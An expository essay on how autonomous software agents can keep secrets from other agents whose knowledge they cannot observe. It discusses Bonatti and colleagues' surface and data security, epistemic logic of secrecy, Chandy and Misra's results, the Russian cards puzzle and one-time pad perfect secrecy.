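# Keeping secrets from agents whose knowledge you cannot see: exact security and its belief-based approximations

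## What it means for an agent to keep a secret

A multi-agent system consists of programs, called agents, that hold their own data, act independently and exchange messages. Agents are useful to each other in large part because they answer each other's questions. Most agents also hold facts that they should share with one agent and withhold from another. Leaving such a fact out of every answer often fails to keep it secret, because the agent that receives an answer can combine it with other information it has stored and infer the fact. Whether that happens depends on the receiving agent's other sources and how it reasons, which the answering agent usually can't see.

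*Secure Agents*, by Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, illustrates the problem with a small military system of two tanks on a mission, a command centre and a tracking agent. The command centre assigns the tanks their tasks and is allowed to know everything about them. The tracker handles their supplies and repairs. It is allowed to ask a tank about its fuel, ammunition and needed repairs, but not to learn its precise location. Suppose a tank tells the tracker that its fuel is low. The fuel level is not secret, but the tracker may infer from it that the tank is at the support centre, and if it has the support centre's coordinates, it then has the tank's location. A footnote concedes that a real tracker would need more than the fuel level, such as the tank's region, which the example omits for brevity. Including the region makes the problem clearer, because the tracker may well have learned it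 from the command centre, and the tank does not see the messages between them.

Bonatti, Kraus and colleagues addressed the protection of data between agents in a 1998 conference paper, *Data-Security in Heterogeneous Agent Systems*. A University of Maryland technical report, *Secure Agents* (1999), followed, and then a 67-page article, *Secure agents* (2003), in the *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The US Army's research bodies were among the funders. Most research on agent security at the time dealt with programs that travel between computers, and tried to protect either the host from the program or the program from the host. Bonatti and colleagues instead studied what an agent reveals while providing ordinary, authorised service. They assume that lower layers of security let the agent identify who is asking and prevent anyone from reading or altering its messages on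 the way. They also point out that a central authority can guard the data in a database, but autonomous agents have no such authority, so each has to guard its own data.

The abstracts of both the report and the article contain the claim that exact security most often requires "knowledge that is impossible to acquire". Whether that is right depends on how exact security is defined, and the definition needs a model of what an agent has available to reason with.

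### Histories, stored facts and inference

Throughout, the answering agent, *a*, holds the secrets and decides what to tell. The receiving agent, *b*, asks questions and may infer a secret from the answers. In the example, the tank is *a* and the tracker is *b*.

In the model, an agent's history is the sequence of messages and actions it has taken part in. A message has a sender, a receiver and a body. The body is either a request or an answer, and an answer is a set of facts. An action includes the name of the agent that requested it. Many sequences of such events could never occur, either because the agent's code never leads to them or because they contain messages from agents that would never write to it. The remaining sequences are the agent's *possible* histories.

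The history determines the agent's state, the set of facts it has stored at that point. Bonatti and colleagues write $O_b(h)$ for the state of *b* after history $h$. A tank's state might consist of three facts: its location is (5, 5), its speed is 25, and its bearing is 120. An agent's fact language is the set of all facts it can represent, and two agents may have different fact languages. For example, the tracker may store distances between tanks in a form that the tank's language lacks.

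An agent *b* may draw conclusions from the facts it stores. Its inference relation, $Cn_b$, maps the set of stored facts to the set of all facts that *b* concludes from them. Bonatti and colleagues place two conditions on this relation. An agent concludes at least what it has stored, $X \subseteq Cn_b(X)$, and running the inferences a second time adds nothing, $Cn_b(Cn_b(X)) = Cn_b(X)$.

These conditions are deliberately weak. An agent may jump to conclusions that normally hold but sometimes do not. The tracker's step from low fuel to the support centre is such a jump, because a tank can run low anywhere. An agent may also stop after a limited number of steps and miss conclusions that do follow, or do no reasoning at all, in which case $Cn_b(X) = X$. The conditions do not imply that an agent with more facts draws more conclusions, so a new fact can lead it to withdraw an earlier conclusion.

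The answering agent *a* has a list for each other agent *b*, written $Sec_a(b)$, of the facts that *a* would like to keep *b* from inferring. The tank's list for the tracker contains every fact of the form "the tank is now at *x*". Its list for the command centre is empty, because the command centre may know everything. Neither list includes the tank's region, although its exact location implies the region. This is consistent with a result by the logicians Xiong and Ågotnes, reproduced in *A logical perspective on intending to keep a true secret* (Aldini, Fazio and colleagues, 2024), that a secret can imply something that is not itself a secret. A designer who also wants to protect the region has to list it.

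### Knowledge, belief and checks

"Knowing" has a strict meaning in this literature. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, define it using an agent's local state, which holds all the information the agent has access to, such as its keys, the messages it has sent and received, and perhaps a clock reading. The agent cannot tell apart two situations in which its local state is the same. It *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every situation that it cannot tell apart from the actual one. The actual situation is always among these, so whatever an agent knows is true, whereas a belief may be false.

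The tank knows its own fuel level, assuming its gauge works, but it has only beliefs about the tracker. It may believe, perhaps wrongly, that the command centre has not passed the region on.

Logicians who define secrecy have had to decide which of the two notions to use. According to Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models*, the usual definition combines one agent's knowledge with the ignorance of all the others: $\varphi$ is a secret of *a* if *a* knows $\varphi$ and no other agent does. On this definition a fact stops being a secret the moment somebody else learns it, whether or not *a* notices. Aldini and colleagues are after something different, the attitude of an agent that intends to keep a secret, and they weaken the second half:

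$$K_a\varphi \;\wedge\; B_a\neg K_b\varphi \;\wedge\; I_a(\varphi \wedge \neg K_b\varphi)$$

Here $K$ stands for knowledge, $B$ for belief and $I$ for intention. Agent *a* knows the fact, *believes* that *b* does not know it, and intends that the fact stay true and *b* stay ignorant of it. The middle condition is a belief because *a* has no direct access to *b*'s mind. So, under this definition, *a* can keep a secret from an agent that has known it all along.

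The inference relation in *Secure Agents* matches neither notion exactly. In Halpern and O'Neill's sense, an agent knows everything that follows from its local state, however hard it would be to work out, and everything it knows is true. The tracker's inference relation contains only what the tracker concludes, and some of those conclusions may be false. A tracker that does no reasoning may know the tank's location, because only one location is consistent with its data, without concluding it. A tracker that reasons badly may conclude the wrong location. *Secure Agents* measures leaks by what the receiving agent concludes, which suits software of limited power. Exact security therefore depends on how the other program works as well as on the data it holds.

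The exact criterion concerns the receiving agent as it really is, whereas a check is a procedure that the answering agent runs before sending an answer, using only the information available to it. A check is *sound* if it passes only answers that meet the exact criterion, and *complete* if it passes every such answer.

| | The check passes the answer | The check blocks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer meets the exact criterion** | Right | Wrong: the agent withholds a harmless answer. A complete check never does this. |
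| **The answer does not meet it** | Wrong: a secret may leak. A sound check never does this. | Right |

A check that is both sound and complete would agree with the exact criterion on every answer. Either property is easy to get alone, since refusing every request is sound and answering every request is complete. Someone guarding a secret cares more about soundness, and the approximate check that Bonatti and colleagues build, which uses bounds on what *b* can infer, gives up completeness to get it.

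### Surface security and the naive rule

The simplest candidate for the criterion is that no secret ever appears in an answer. Bonatti and colleagues call this surface security. A history of *a* is surface secure with respect to *b* if every answer $Ans$ that *a* sends to *b* in it satisfies

$$Ans \cap Sec_a(b) = \varnothing.$$

To apply this rule, the tank needs only the answer it is about to send, its own list, and the tracker's identity. The rule is attractive because it requires no other information about the tracker. *Secure Agents* describes it as the standard approach and allows that it may be good enough against simple clients.

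A rule that checks answers one at a time, and only for their wording, does not protect a secret from a client that reasons. It allows the report of low fuel, since a fuel level is not a location, but the tracker can still infer the location with a guess about support centres. *Secure Agents* has a second case that needs no such guess. The tracker learns where the tank was thirty minutes ago, and that it has since moved at a constant speed along a fixed bearing. If the speed is 55 km/h, the tank is now 27.5 km further along that bearing. In setting up the example, *Secure Agents* says that the tank may disclose its speed and bearing, and perhaps even an old position, without harm. None of these facts is secret, and each is harmless without the others, but together they reveal the tank's current location.

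Defining *a* as secure if *b* can never deduce any of *a*'s secrets makes *a*'s security depend on what other agents tell *b*. Bonatti and colleagues call this the naive approach and reject it for that reason. Suppose the command centre tells the tracker where the tank is. The tracker can now infer one of the tank's secrets, so the tank counts as insecure even if it has never answered a request. Nothing the tank does or refrains from doing can change this, so the rule is useless as a guide to its conduct.

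The usual logical definition of a secret has the same feature. Once the command centre has spoken, the tracker also knows the location, so it is no longer the tank's secret, whatever the tank did. This is appropriate for a definition of *being* a secret, which describes who knows what at a given moment. Whether an agent has *kept* the secret depends on what its own messages changed, so we have to compare two moments to find out.

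### Data security

The exact criterion, which Bonatti and colleagues call data security, is based on this comparison. An agent is responsible only for its own answers, and it is secure if none of them ever adds to the secrets that the receiving agent can infer. The formal version needs two preliminary notions.

One is the set of secrets that *b* can infer after a given history $h_b$:

$$\mathrm{Violated}(h_b) = Cn_b(O_b(h_b)) \cap Sec_a(b).$$

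Read from the inside out, the formula starts with what *b* has stored after $h_b$, adds everything *b* concludes from that, and keeps whatever is on *a*'s list for *b*. It does not test whether the conclusion is true. The tank example adds the condition that the location the tracker infers must be the actual one, but if the tank's list holds every possible location, as it does in the example, then a wrong guess is also a violation under the definition as written.

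The other notion is compatibility. The histories of agents *a* and *b* will differ, because each deals with third parties. The histories are compatible if they match once we remove everything except the messages between *a* and *b*, and so could be the two agents' views of the same course of events.

Now take a history $h_a$ of the answering agent. Let $e$ be any answer that *a* sends to *b* in it, let $h$ be the part of $h_a$ before $e$, and write $h \cdot e$ for $h$ followed by $e$. The history $h_a$ is data secure with respect to *b* if, for every such $e$ and every $h_b$ for which $h_b \cdot e$ is a possible history of *b* compatible with $h \cdot e$,

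$$\mathrm{Violated}(h_b) \supseteq \mathrm{Violated}(h_b \cdot e).$$

The agent *a* is data secure with respect to *b* if all its possible histories are data secure. This means that for every history of *b* that fits the messages the two have exchanged, the answer lets *b* infer no secret that it could not already infer.

This definition removes the paradox of the silent tank. An agent that sends no answers has no $e$ to test, so it is data secure, and the command centre's disclosures can violate only the command centre's own data security. The definition is much weaker than total secrecy, the condition studied by Halpern and O'Neill under which *b* can never rule out any state of *a*. The tank may tell the tracker a great deal, provided that none of it reveals a new location.

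The words "for every $h_b$" make the condition demanding. Bonatti and colleagues give a case in which the report of low fuel is harmless because the command centre has already sent the tracker the tank's location, so the tracker can infer nothing new from the fuel level. For this to hold, every possible history of the tracker that contains the question about fuel and its answer must also contain the command centre's message at an earlier point; it is not enough that the command centre actually sent it. If there is even one possible history without that message, in which the tracker stores the fuel level and draws its conclusion, the answer fails the condition.

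Suppose the command centre writes to the tank, "I have already told the tracker where you are." The tank now has good evidence that its answer would do no harm, but this evidence makes no difference under the definition. Compatibility depends only on the messages between the tank and the tracker, so a tracker history without any disclosure remains compatible with the tank's history. If that history is among the tracker's possible histories, the fuel report still fails. Data security therefore guarantees that no new secret would have got out under any possible tracker history that fits their exchange, including the actual one.

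The case of the moving tank shows how the criterion handles facts that are dangerous only together. If the tracker assumes steady motion and has no source but the tank, the tank can disclose its speed and then its bearing, but not its old position after that. If it discloses the old position first, it can add the speed but must then withhold the bearing. The criterion bans none of these facts in itself; what the tank may disclose next depends on what it has already disclosed. If the tracker has other sources, the tank can disclose less. If the tracker has learned the speed and bearing in even one possible history, for example because the command centre sometimes passes them on, the old position fails the criterion even as the tank's first answer.

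The definition also allows an agent to give an answer that later helps reveal a secret. Suppose the command centre can disclose the speed and the bearing only at a later time, so that no possible history of the tracker contains them when the tank answers. The tank may then disclose the old position. When the command centre later sends the speed and the bearing, the tracker works out the location. The tank remains data secure, because none of its own answers enlarged the set of secrets that the tracker could infer at the time. Responsibility falls wholly on whoever supplies the last piece, because agents are responsible only for their own answers. This may seem too lenient towards an agent that could have expected others to supply the remaining pieces. A stricter rule would have to take into account messages that other agents have not yet sent.

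In the inclusion, "before" and "after" refer to what *b* can infer at those moments, not to what it has ever been told. A tracker that once heard the location and has since deleted it can no longer infer it, so repeating the location is a new violation. The inclusion can also be strict, when *a*'s answer persuades *b* that a secret it had correctly inferred is false. Bonatti and colleagues note that the definition allows this and add that it is desirable but probably hard to do.

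*Agent-based Epistemic Secrecy* (Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner, 2012) also makes an exemption for what the receiver already has. It starts from the idea that an agent preserves secrecy if, from its own point of view, none of its actions leaves another agent believing something it wants to hide from that agent, unless the other agent believed it already. Like *Secure Agents*, it attaches each secret to a particular agent, but it handles prior disclosure differently. An agent that finds out a third party has told the secret should remove it from its list of secrets. In *Secure Agents* the list can stay the same, because the comparison of before with after already allows for the disclosure.

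### When the simple rule is enough

Surface security is easy to apply, but data security is the actual goal, and in general neither implies the other. The fuel report is surface secure but not data secure. Conversely, suppose *a* sends *b* a secret that *b* can already infer in every possible history that fits their exchange. Surface security fails because *a*'s answer contains a secret, but data security holds because *b* can infer no more secrets than before. *Secure Agents* describes this as a tactic familiar to double-crossers, who can freely pass on secrets that the other side already has.

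Under two assumptions about the receiving agent, surface security does imply data security, and Bonatti and colleagues prove it as their first theorem. The first assumption is that *b* does no reasoning, $Cn_b(X) = X$. The second is that on receiving an answer *b* adds exactly its contents to its store:

$$O_b(h_b \cdot e) = O_b(h_b) \cup Ans.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Since *b* concludes only what it has stored, the secrets it can infer after the answer are the secrets in its store:

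$$\mathrm{Violated}(h_b \cdot e) = (O_b(h_b) \cup Ans) \cap Sec_a(b).$$

The right-hand side is the union of $\mathrm{Violated}(h_b)$, the secrets already in the store, and $Ans \cap Sec_a(b)$, the secrets in the answer. Surface security makes the second set empty, so the set after the answer equals the set before it, and the inclusion holds.

Both assumptions are needed to ensure that *b* stores what it receives and does nothing else with it. Without the first, the tracker infers location from fuel. Without the second, an answer could cause *b* to store something besides the answer's contents, such as its arrival time or a fact that *b* looks up in response, which might be on the list.

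A check is *conditionally sound* if its soundness rests on an assumption about the receiving agent. Comparing an answer with the list is a conditionally sound check for data security, because it is sound if *b* only stores what it receives and does no reasoning. Even then the check is not complete, since it blocks secrets that *b* already has from other sources. Bonatti and colleagues describe a system without other sources, in which there are just two agents and *b* starts with an empty store, stores only *a*'s answers and does no reasoning. Before the first answer, *b* can infer no secrets. The first answer that contains a secret therefore enlarges the set of secrets *b* can infer, and an answer without one leaves the set unchanged. In that system surface security and data security coincide, and the comparison is both sound and complete.

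The tracker is very different from this because it reasons and talks to the command centre. But the result shows what kind of information would let us replace the exact rule with a simple one, and all of it is about the receiving agent.

*Secure Agents* covers both data security, which protects secrets, and action security. A history of *a* is action secure if the actions that *a* has carried out at *b*'s request contain no sequence that *a*'s designer has forbidden for *b*. For example, the tank may go for repairs when the tracker asks but may not change its speed or its route. The tank can check action security against its own record of what it did and for whom. It cannot check data security this way, because the definition depends on the tracker's possible histories, stored facts and inference relation, none of which are in the tank's record.

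## Why the agent cannot know enough to decide exactly

Bonatti and colleagues explain in three places why exact security is out of reach, and the explanations differ in strength. In the abstract they call the knowledge it requires impossible to acquire, at least most often. In the introduction they write that *a* usually can't, in practice, have correct and complete information about *b*'s state, inference relation and history, and that maintaining true security is therefore infeasible. Where they introduce their approximations, they claim only that finding these things out is in general very difficult. They do not set the reasoning out in steps, but it comes to this:

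1. Whether an answer is data secure depends on the receiving agent's possible histories, on what it stores after each of them, on its fact language and on its inference relation.
2. The answering agent observes only its own messages and actions.
3. These observations, together with whatever its designer has built in, leave open facts about the receiving agent that decide whether an answer is data secure.
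4. So no check that the answering agent can run passes all the data-secure answers and no others.

Step 1 only restates the definition. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about how a system is built, so they may be true of some systems but not others.

In the tank example, the tank does not see what the command centre sends the tracker, and it does not know whether the tracker keeps or even believes what it receives. Bonatti and colleagues also describe a tank that is wrong about the tracker's fact language. It does not know that the tracker stores distances, and it wrongly believes that the tracker can represent regions. The tank also cannot tell from a request for a fuel level what the tracker will conclude from the reply.

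### Two systems that look the same to the tank

The tank is also missing many facts about the tracker that don't affect any answer. The argument works only if, in some case, the missing fact changes the verdict.

In the more realistic version of the fuel example, the tracker needs both the tank's region and its fuel level to infer where the tank is. Each region has one support centre, and the tracker knows the coordinates of them all. If it also knows the tank's region and learns that fuel is low, it concludes that the tank is at that region's support centre. The region is not on the tank's list of secrets.

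Two systems differ only in whether the tracker can learn the tank's region. In the leaky system, the command centre's program sometimes sends the tracker the region. In the tight system, no agent's program ever sends it, and the tracker has no other way to get it. In both systems, the tank runs the same program, has the same list, and has taken part in the same history, which ends with the tracker asking for the tank's fuel level. The fuel is low.

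In the leaky system, the true answer is not data secure. In one possible history, the tracker has received the region but not the location, and the answer then lets it infer the location. In the tight system, the answer is data secure because no possible history of the tracker contains the region.

A check's only input is the tank's information, which is the same in both systems, so the check must give the same verdict in both. If it passes the answer, it is unsound, because it allows the leak in the leaky system. If it blocks the answer, it is incomplete, because the answer is harmless in the tight system. Choosing the verdict at random does not help, because any chance of passing the answer risks a leak in the leaky system, and any chance of blocking it risks a needless refusal in the tight one.

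*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves a general principle with the same structure. If a condition must hold whenever an agent performs some action, then the agent must *know* that it holds whenever it performs the action. Otherwise, the condition would fail in some situation that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one, and the agent would perform the action there too. One of Moses's examples is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it turns her away. Paying her would have done no harm, but the machine had to refuse because, with the same information, it would also have paid a customer with an empty account.

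Applied to secrets, the principle identifies the most generous check that is still sound. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all systems that the tank's information leaves open, with the actual system among them. The check is:

$$\text{pass } Ans \iff Ans \text{ is data secure in every } S \in \mathcal{S}.$$

This check is sound because the actual system is in $\mathcal{S}$. No sound check can pass more, because any further answer fails in some system that the tank can't rule out, and that system might be the actual one. The price is the set of answers that are harmless in the actual system but not in all the others. Better information shrinks $\mathcal{S}$ and lets more answers through. Wrong information is dangerous, because a tank that has mistakenly excluded the actual system may pass an answer that leaks. Soundness is then conditional on the tank's being right about what it excludes. (All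 this leaves aside computation, a separate obstacle: for programs in general the exact question is undecidable even with full information.)

The argument rules out a check that is both sound and complete, but not one that is only sound, so the introduction's claim that true security is infeasible goes further than the premises allow. A tank that never answers is data secure and needs to know nothing about the tracker. Less drastically, a tank can stay secure by giving only answers that are safe whatever the other agent knows. But if its information leaves open both the leaky and the tight system, it can't stay secure and also answer every harmless question.

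### What one process can learn about another

The second premise, that an agent observes only its own messages and actions, is the usual assumption in the theory of distributed computing, which has worked out its consequences in detail. Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, study processes that communicate only by sending and receiving messages. A process has access to its own state but not to the state of any other. A computation of the whole system is a sequence of events, each of which is a send, a receive or an internal step at a single process. Two computations $x$ and $y$ are isomorphic with respect to a process $P$, written $x\,[P]\,y$, if the events at $P$ are the same in both. Knowledge then has a short definition:

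$$(P \text{ knows } \varphi) \text{ at } x \iff \varphi \text{ holds at every } y \text{ with } x\,[P]\,y.$$

This is the strict notion of knowledge that Halpern and O'Neill use, with the process's whole sequence of events as its local state.

Chandy and Misra show that a process can't track a changing fact about another process exactly at all times. Suppose the tracker stores the region at some moment. This event happens at the tracker, so the tank's own sequence of events is the same just before and just after it. The tank therefore can't tell the two moments apart, and at both it is unsure whether the tracker has the region. The same argument applies to any fact that depends only on the tracker's state, including what the tracker concludes. It so covers the inference relation in Bonatti and colleagues' definition, even though that relation need not give the tracker knowledge in the strict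 sense.

A tank could always be sure whether the tracker knows the region only if the answer never changed. Each event occurs at either the tank or the tracker and leaves the other's record unchanged. If each record alone were always enough to determine the answer, no event could change it, because the unchanged record would still give the same answer.

The tank can later come to know that the tracker has learned the region, but only by receiving a message. A chain of messages must run from the tracker to the tank after the tracker learned the region, though it may pass through other agents. A note from the command centre that the tracker has acknowledged the region would be enough, but a note that the centre has *sent* the region would not, because that message may still be on its way. In Chandy and Misra's terms, receiving a message can rule out computations that a process had considered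 possible. Sending one can't, so it never teaches the tank anything about the state of the other agents.

### Knowing that another agent does not know

To justify reporting its fuel level, the tank would need to know that the tracker does *not* have the region. This is much harder to know. If the tracker never deletes anything, "the tracker has the region" stays true once it is true, but "the tracker does not have the region" may become false between the time the command centre writes it and the time the tank reads it.

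Two of Chandy and Misra's theorems together imply that if the tank knows at some moment that the tracker lacks the region, the tracker can get it later only through a chain of messages that starts at the tank after that moment.

To see why, suppose the tracker gets the region later without such a chain. Then nothing the tank did in the meantime influenced how the tracker got it. So there is another possible computation in which the tracker has done everything it actually did, including getting the region, while the tank has done only what it had done by the earlier moment. At that earlier moment the tank could not tell this computation from the actual one, so it did not know that the tracker lacked the region.

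This means that once the command centre has the region and is free to pass it on, the tank can't know that the tracker lacks it. This is true even if the tracker does lack it and the command centre never passes it on, because the tank can't observe the channel that could carry it. The tank can know that the tracker lacks a reading from the tank's own gauge, as long as the tank has sent the reading to nobody and nobody can work it out from other facts. Any chain that brings the reading to the tracker has to start at the tank.

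The command centre could restore some of this knowledge by promising not to pass on the region until the tank releases it. If the command centre's program guarantees that it keeps such promises, any later disclosure to the tracker again requires a message from the tank. But the tank's knowledge then depends on a fact about the command centre's program, which the tank can't observe either. Someone must have told the tank this fact, or the tank's designer must have built it in.

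These theorems assume that there are no clocks and that a message can take any length of time to arrive. Under the same assumptions, Chandy and Misra show that no process can be sure whether another has failed, because a silent process may only be slow. They add that most of their results do not carry over to models that include time or replace knowledge with belief.

Agents with clocks can learn from silence. In an example from Moses, four agents in a line each have a number, and the agent at one end has to print the largest. An agent forwards a number only if it is larger than any it has sent before, and each message takes one tick of the clock. The end agent receives 100 at the first tick and then nothing. If it knows that the line is three links long, then at the third tick it knows that 100 is the largest, because a larger number would have arrived by then. If the command centre always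 copied the tank on its messages to the tracker, and messages always took one second, the tank could conclude from a second of silence that the command centre had sent nothing before that second began. It still could not rule out a message sent half a second ago. How much the tank can learn about the tracker's ignorance therefore depends on the network as well as on the definition of knowledge.

### What the exact criterion needs

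Chandy and Misra's results concern the tracker's actual state. Data security does not depend on that state, because its criterion covers every possible tracker history that fits the exchange between the agent and the tracker.

For a fixed system, then, whether an answer is data secure depends only on what the tank and the tracker have said to each other, which is in the tank's own record. If the tank had a complete description of the system, it could in principle work out whether any answer is data secure without observing the tracker. That description would have to cover which agents can write to the tracker, what they can send, what the tracker stores and how it reasons. This is why the proof above compared two systems rather than two runs of the same system. In the leaky system, the fuel report is not data secure even in a run where the command centre sends nothing.

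Bonatti and colleagues therefore overstate what their own definition requires when they write that *a* needs to know *b*'s "true" history and state. The tank needs to know which histories the tracker could have, and the rules by which the tracker stores facts and draws conclusions from them. This is knowledge about how programs work, which a designer can sometimes have. The agents in the example could well all belong to one army, which could give the tank's developers the code of the tracker and the command centre. The claim that such knowledge is impossible to acquire fits better where the client belongs to another organisation, changes its software without notice, or passes what it learns to people and hears things back from them. The abstract's "most often" is a judgement about how common such systems are, and Bonatti and colleagues offer no count to support it.

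The tank also doesn't need the whole description to decide about one answer. For the fuel report, once it knows how the tracker reasons about support centres, it only needs to know whether anyone can give the tracker the region. Moses makes a similar observation about finding the largest number. If each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the end agent needs only one message. But if that agent can't rule out that there are others it hasn't heard of, even the numbers of all existing agents are not enough.

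The argument fails at its first step for action security, because the tank can check that criterion against its own record without modeling the tracker. The forbidden list can also include requests to third parties that the tank refuses to make on the tracker's behalf, and any such request would also be in that record.

Bonatti and colleagues keep the criterion this simple by letting the designer forbid particular actions without forbidding everything that has the same effect. They cite e-mail as a precedent, since a user may write to another user's mailbox file only through an approved mail program and not directly, even where the result would be identical. The drawback is that the criterion can miss indirect influence. If the tracker persuades the command centre to order a change of route, the tank's record lists the action as done for the command centre, and the tank remains action secure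 with respect to the tracker.

### A closed system: the Russian cards problem

Data security can be decided exactly where the rules fix everything the receiving agent could know, as a card puzzle shows. The puzzle became well known through the Moscow Mathematics Olympiad of 2000, although *Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem* traces it to Kirkman in 1847. Anne and Bill each draw three cards from a pack of seven, numbered 0 to 6, and Cath gets the remaining card. Anne and Bill want to tell each other their hands, but they can speak only in public and must tell the truth. Cath must not learn who holds any of the other six cards.

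Suppose Anne has cards 0, 1 and 2 (written 012), Bill has 345, and Cath has 6. Anne is the answering agent, and Cath is the receiving agent because she hears everything. Anne has every kind of fact about Cath that the tank lacked about the tracker. Everyone knows the pack, the size of each hand, and that players see only their own cards. There are no private messages. Cyriac and Krishnan (2008), in *Lower Bound for the Communication Complexity of the Russian Cards Problem*, make the usual assumption that the players are perfect logicians who know everything that follows from what they know. There are $\binom{7}{3} \times \binom{4}{3} = 140$ possible deals. Anne's hand leaves four of them possible, and Cath's leaves 20.

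van Ditmarsch (2004), in *The case of the hidden hand*, gives a solution in which Anne says: "My hand of cards is one of 012, 034, 056, 135, 246." To test whether this is safe, we take each card that Cath might hold and strike out the hands that contain it. Each of the other six cards must then occur in at least one of the remaining hands and be missing from at least one. If a card were in all of them, Cath would know that Anne had it. If it were in none, Cath would know that Bill had it.

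| Cath's card | Hands that Anne may still have |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 034, 056, 135 |
| 3 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 012, 034, 135 |

Every row passes. In the last row, which is the actual one, card 0 is in 012 and 034 but not 135, card 1 is in 012 and 135 but not 034, card 3 is in 034 and 135 but not 012, and cards 2, 4 and 5 are each in only one hand.

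Bill, however, learns Anne's whole hand at once, because every hand on the list except 012 contains one of his cards. He would learn her hand under any deal that fits the announcement. Any two hands on the list share at most one card, so together they cover at least five of the seven cards. Bill holds three cards, so at least one of them must be in one of those two hands, and he can rule that hand out.

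Anne still does not know Bill's hand. Cyriac and Krishnan prove that no single announcement can solve the whole problem. Anne would make the same announcement in all four deals that she can't tell apart, so she can't tell them apart afterwards. Bill has to reply, and "Cath has card 6" is enough. This tells Cath nothing new, as *A Distributed Computing Perspective of Unconditionally Secure Information Transmission* (2020) points out.

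The test covers all seven cards that Cath might hold, including the three in Anne's own hand, even though Anne can see that Cath does not have those. *Keeping secrets with public communication* (van Ditmarsch, 2002) has an example that shows why Anne can't leave them out. Suppose she says, "I have 012, or I have none of those cards." If Cath holds 6, she can narrow Anne's hand to 012 or 345. Each of these six cards is in only one of the two possible hands, so Cath cannot tell whether Anne holds it. The same is true if Cath holds 3, 4 or 5, and Anne knows that Cath holds one of these four cards. Anne can therefore be certain that her words alone do not reveal any of her cards to Cath.

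But Cath can reason about why Anne was willing to say it. If Anne had 345, then as far as she knew, Cath might hold 0. In that case Cath would know that Anne does not have 012, and would conclude that Anne has none of those cards and that Bill has 1 and 2. Anne would not have taken that risk, so she must have 012, and Cath knows her whole hand.

Anne's mistake was to use private evidence, her own cards, to decide that it was safe to speak. Anyone who knows that she speaks only when it is safe can work back from her decision to that evidence. An announcement that passes the test for all seven cards avoids this weakness, because Anne could have spoken with any hand on the list. Van Ditmarsch requires that Cath's ignorance be *common knowledge* after each announcement: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

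The card game also gives a reason why data security doesn't let the tank take into account the command centre's report that the tracker already has its location. If the tank answered only when it had such private evidence, a clever client would learn something from the fact that it answered.

In the card game, Anne has a sound and complete test that she can apply to any list of hands. It passes every safe list and no others. Van Ditmarsch also proves that a procedure can determine, for any deal of cards, whether two players can exchange their hands safely at all. He calls it crude because it goes through every possible announcement. There are 35 possible hands, and Anne's list must include her own, so her opening announcement could be any of $2^{34}$ lists, or about 17 billion. That number is still finite, and Anne can do all of this without learning anything more about Cath.

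The test covers only what Cath can conclude with certainty, not what she can reasonably guess. Before Anne speaks, Cath should think it equally likely that Anne or Bill has card 0. Afterwards, two of the three hands Anne could still have contain it. If Anne was equally likely to make this announcement with any of the three, the probability that she has card 0 rose from 1/2 to 2/3. *Combinatorial Solutions Providing Improved Security for the Generalized Russian Cards Problem* (2012) therefore defines grades of security by the probability that the announcer holds a given card.

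Few real exchanges are as closed as this one. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (2025) gives the everyday example of an unsigned post on a message board, which may identify its writer to readers with the right background knowledge. Unlike Anne, who has a list of what Cath might know, the writer has no such list for the readers.

Even in the card game, Anne needs to know more than the rules of the deal, because the same announcement can be safe or unsafe depending on what Cath knows about the plan behind it. Suppose that Anne drops 246 from her list and names only 012, 034, 056 and 135. This list fails the test because if Cath held card 0, only 135 would remain possible, and if she held card 1, both remaining hands would contain 0. Cath, who actually holds card 6, can then reason as before that Anne would not have taken these risks unless Anne held both 0 and 1, so her hand must be 012.

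If Anne instead *adds* a hand, 245, to the original five, the longer list passes the test and seems to reveal less. But 245 and 246 share two cards, and if Bill held 013, he could not tell which of them Anne had. If everyone knows that the exchange is to be complete after two announcements, Cath can infer that Anne has neither hand, because with either one Anne could not have been sure that Bill would learn her hand. Ruling out both leaves Cath with the four-hand list that fails the test, and she works out Anne's hand. If it is not common knowledge that two announcements will be enough, Cath can't rule out those hands this way, and van Ditmarsch calculates that her ignorance remains common knowledge after both Anne and Bill have spoken.

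## Guarantees that hold whatever the other agent knows

Cryptographers routinely give guarantees that assume very little about the opponent. This is the main objection to Bonatti and colleagues, since a tank that gave only answers with such guarantees would not need to study the tracker at all. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which useful answers can be guaranteed in this way.

### Perfect secrecy

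Claude Shannon described the classic guarantee of this kind in 1949, for encrypted messages. Suppose the tank wants to tell the command centre by radio whether it is at the support centre ($s = 1$) or not ($s = 0$), and the tracker can overhear. The tank can encrypt this single bit with a one-time pad. It already shares a key $k$ with the command centre, the result of a fair coin toss that nobody else has seen. The tank transmits $c = s \oplus k$, where $\oplus$ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The command centre recovers $s$ by computing $c \oplus k$.

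Say the tracker's prior probability that the tank is at the support centre is $p$, and it hears $c = 1$. Because the coin is fair, a 1 had the same chance of being sent in either case, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s = 1 \mid c = 1) = \frac{\tfrac12\,p}{\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p)} = p.$$

The same happens with $c = 0$. Halpern and O'Neill state Shannon's condition as the requirement that the probability of the secret after the exchange equal its prior probability. Since this holds for every $p$, the tank can ignore what the tracker believed and who told it what. It does need to know that the coin used for the key was fair and that the tracker has no information about the result. It must also use the key only once. If it encrypts a second bit with the same $k$, the tracker can combine the two transmissions and learn whether the secret bits are equal.

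The pad protects a message from someone who is not supposed to learn anything from it. In *Secure Agents*, the tracker asks the questions, and an answer is useful to the tracker only if it changes the tracker's beliefs. Dwork and Naor (2010) draw the same contrast between encryption and databases in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. The recipient of an encrypted message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the legitimate user of a database is also the person who might misuse it.

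An answer could still be informative about fuel and perfectly secret about location, but only if the tracker regards the two as independent. With the pad, the tank creates the independence by tossing a coin, but it cannot control how the tracker thinks fuel levels relate to support centres.

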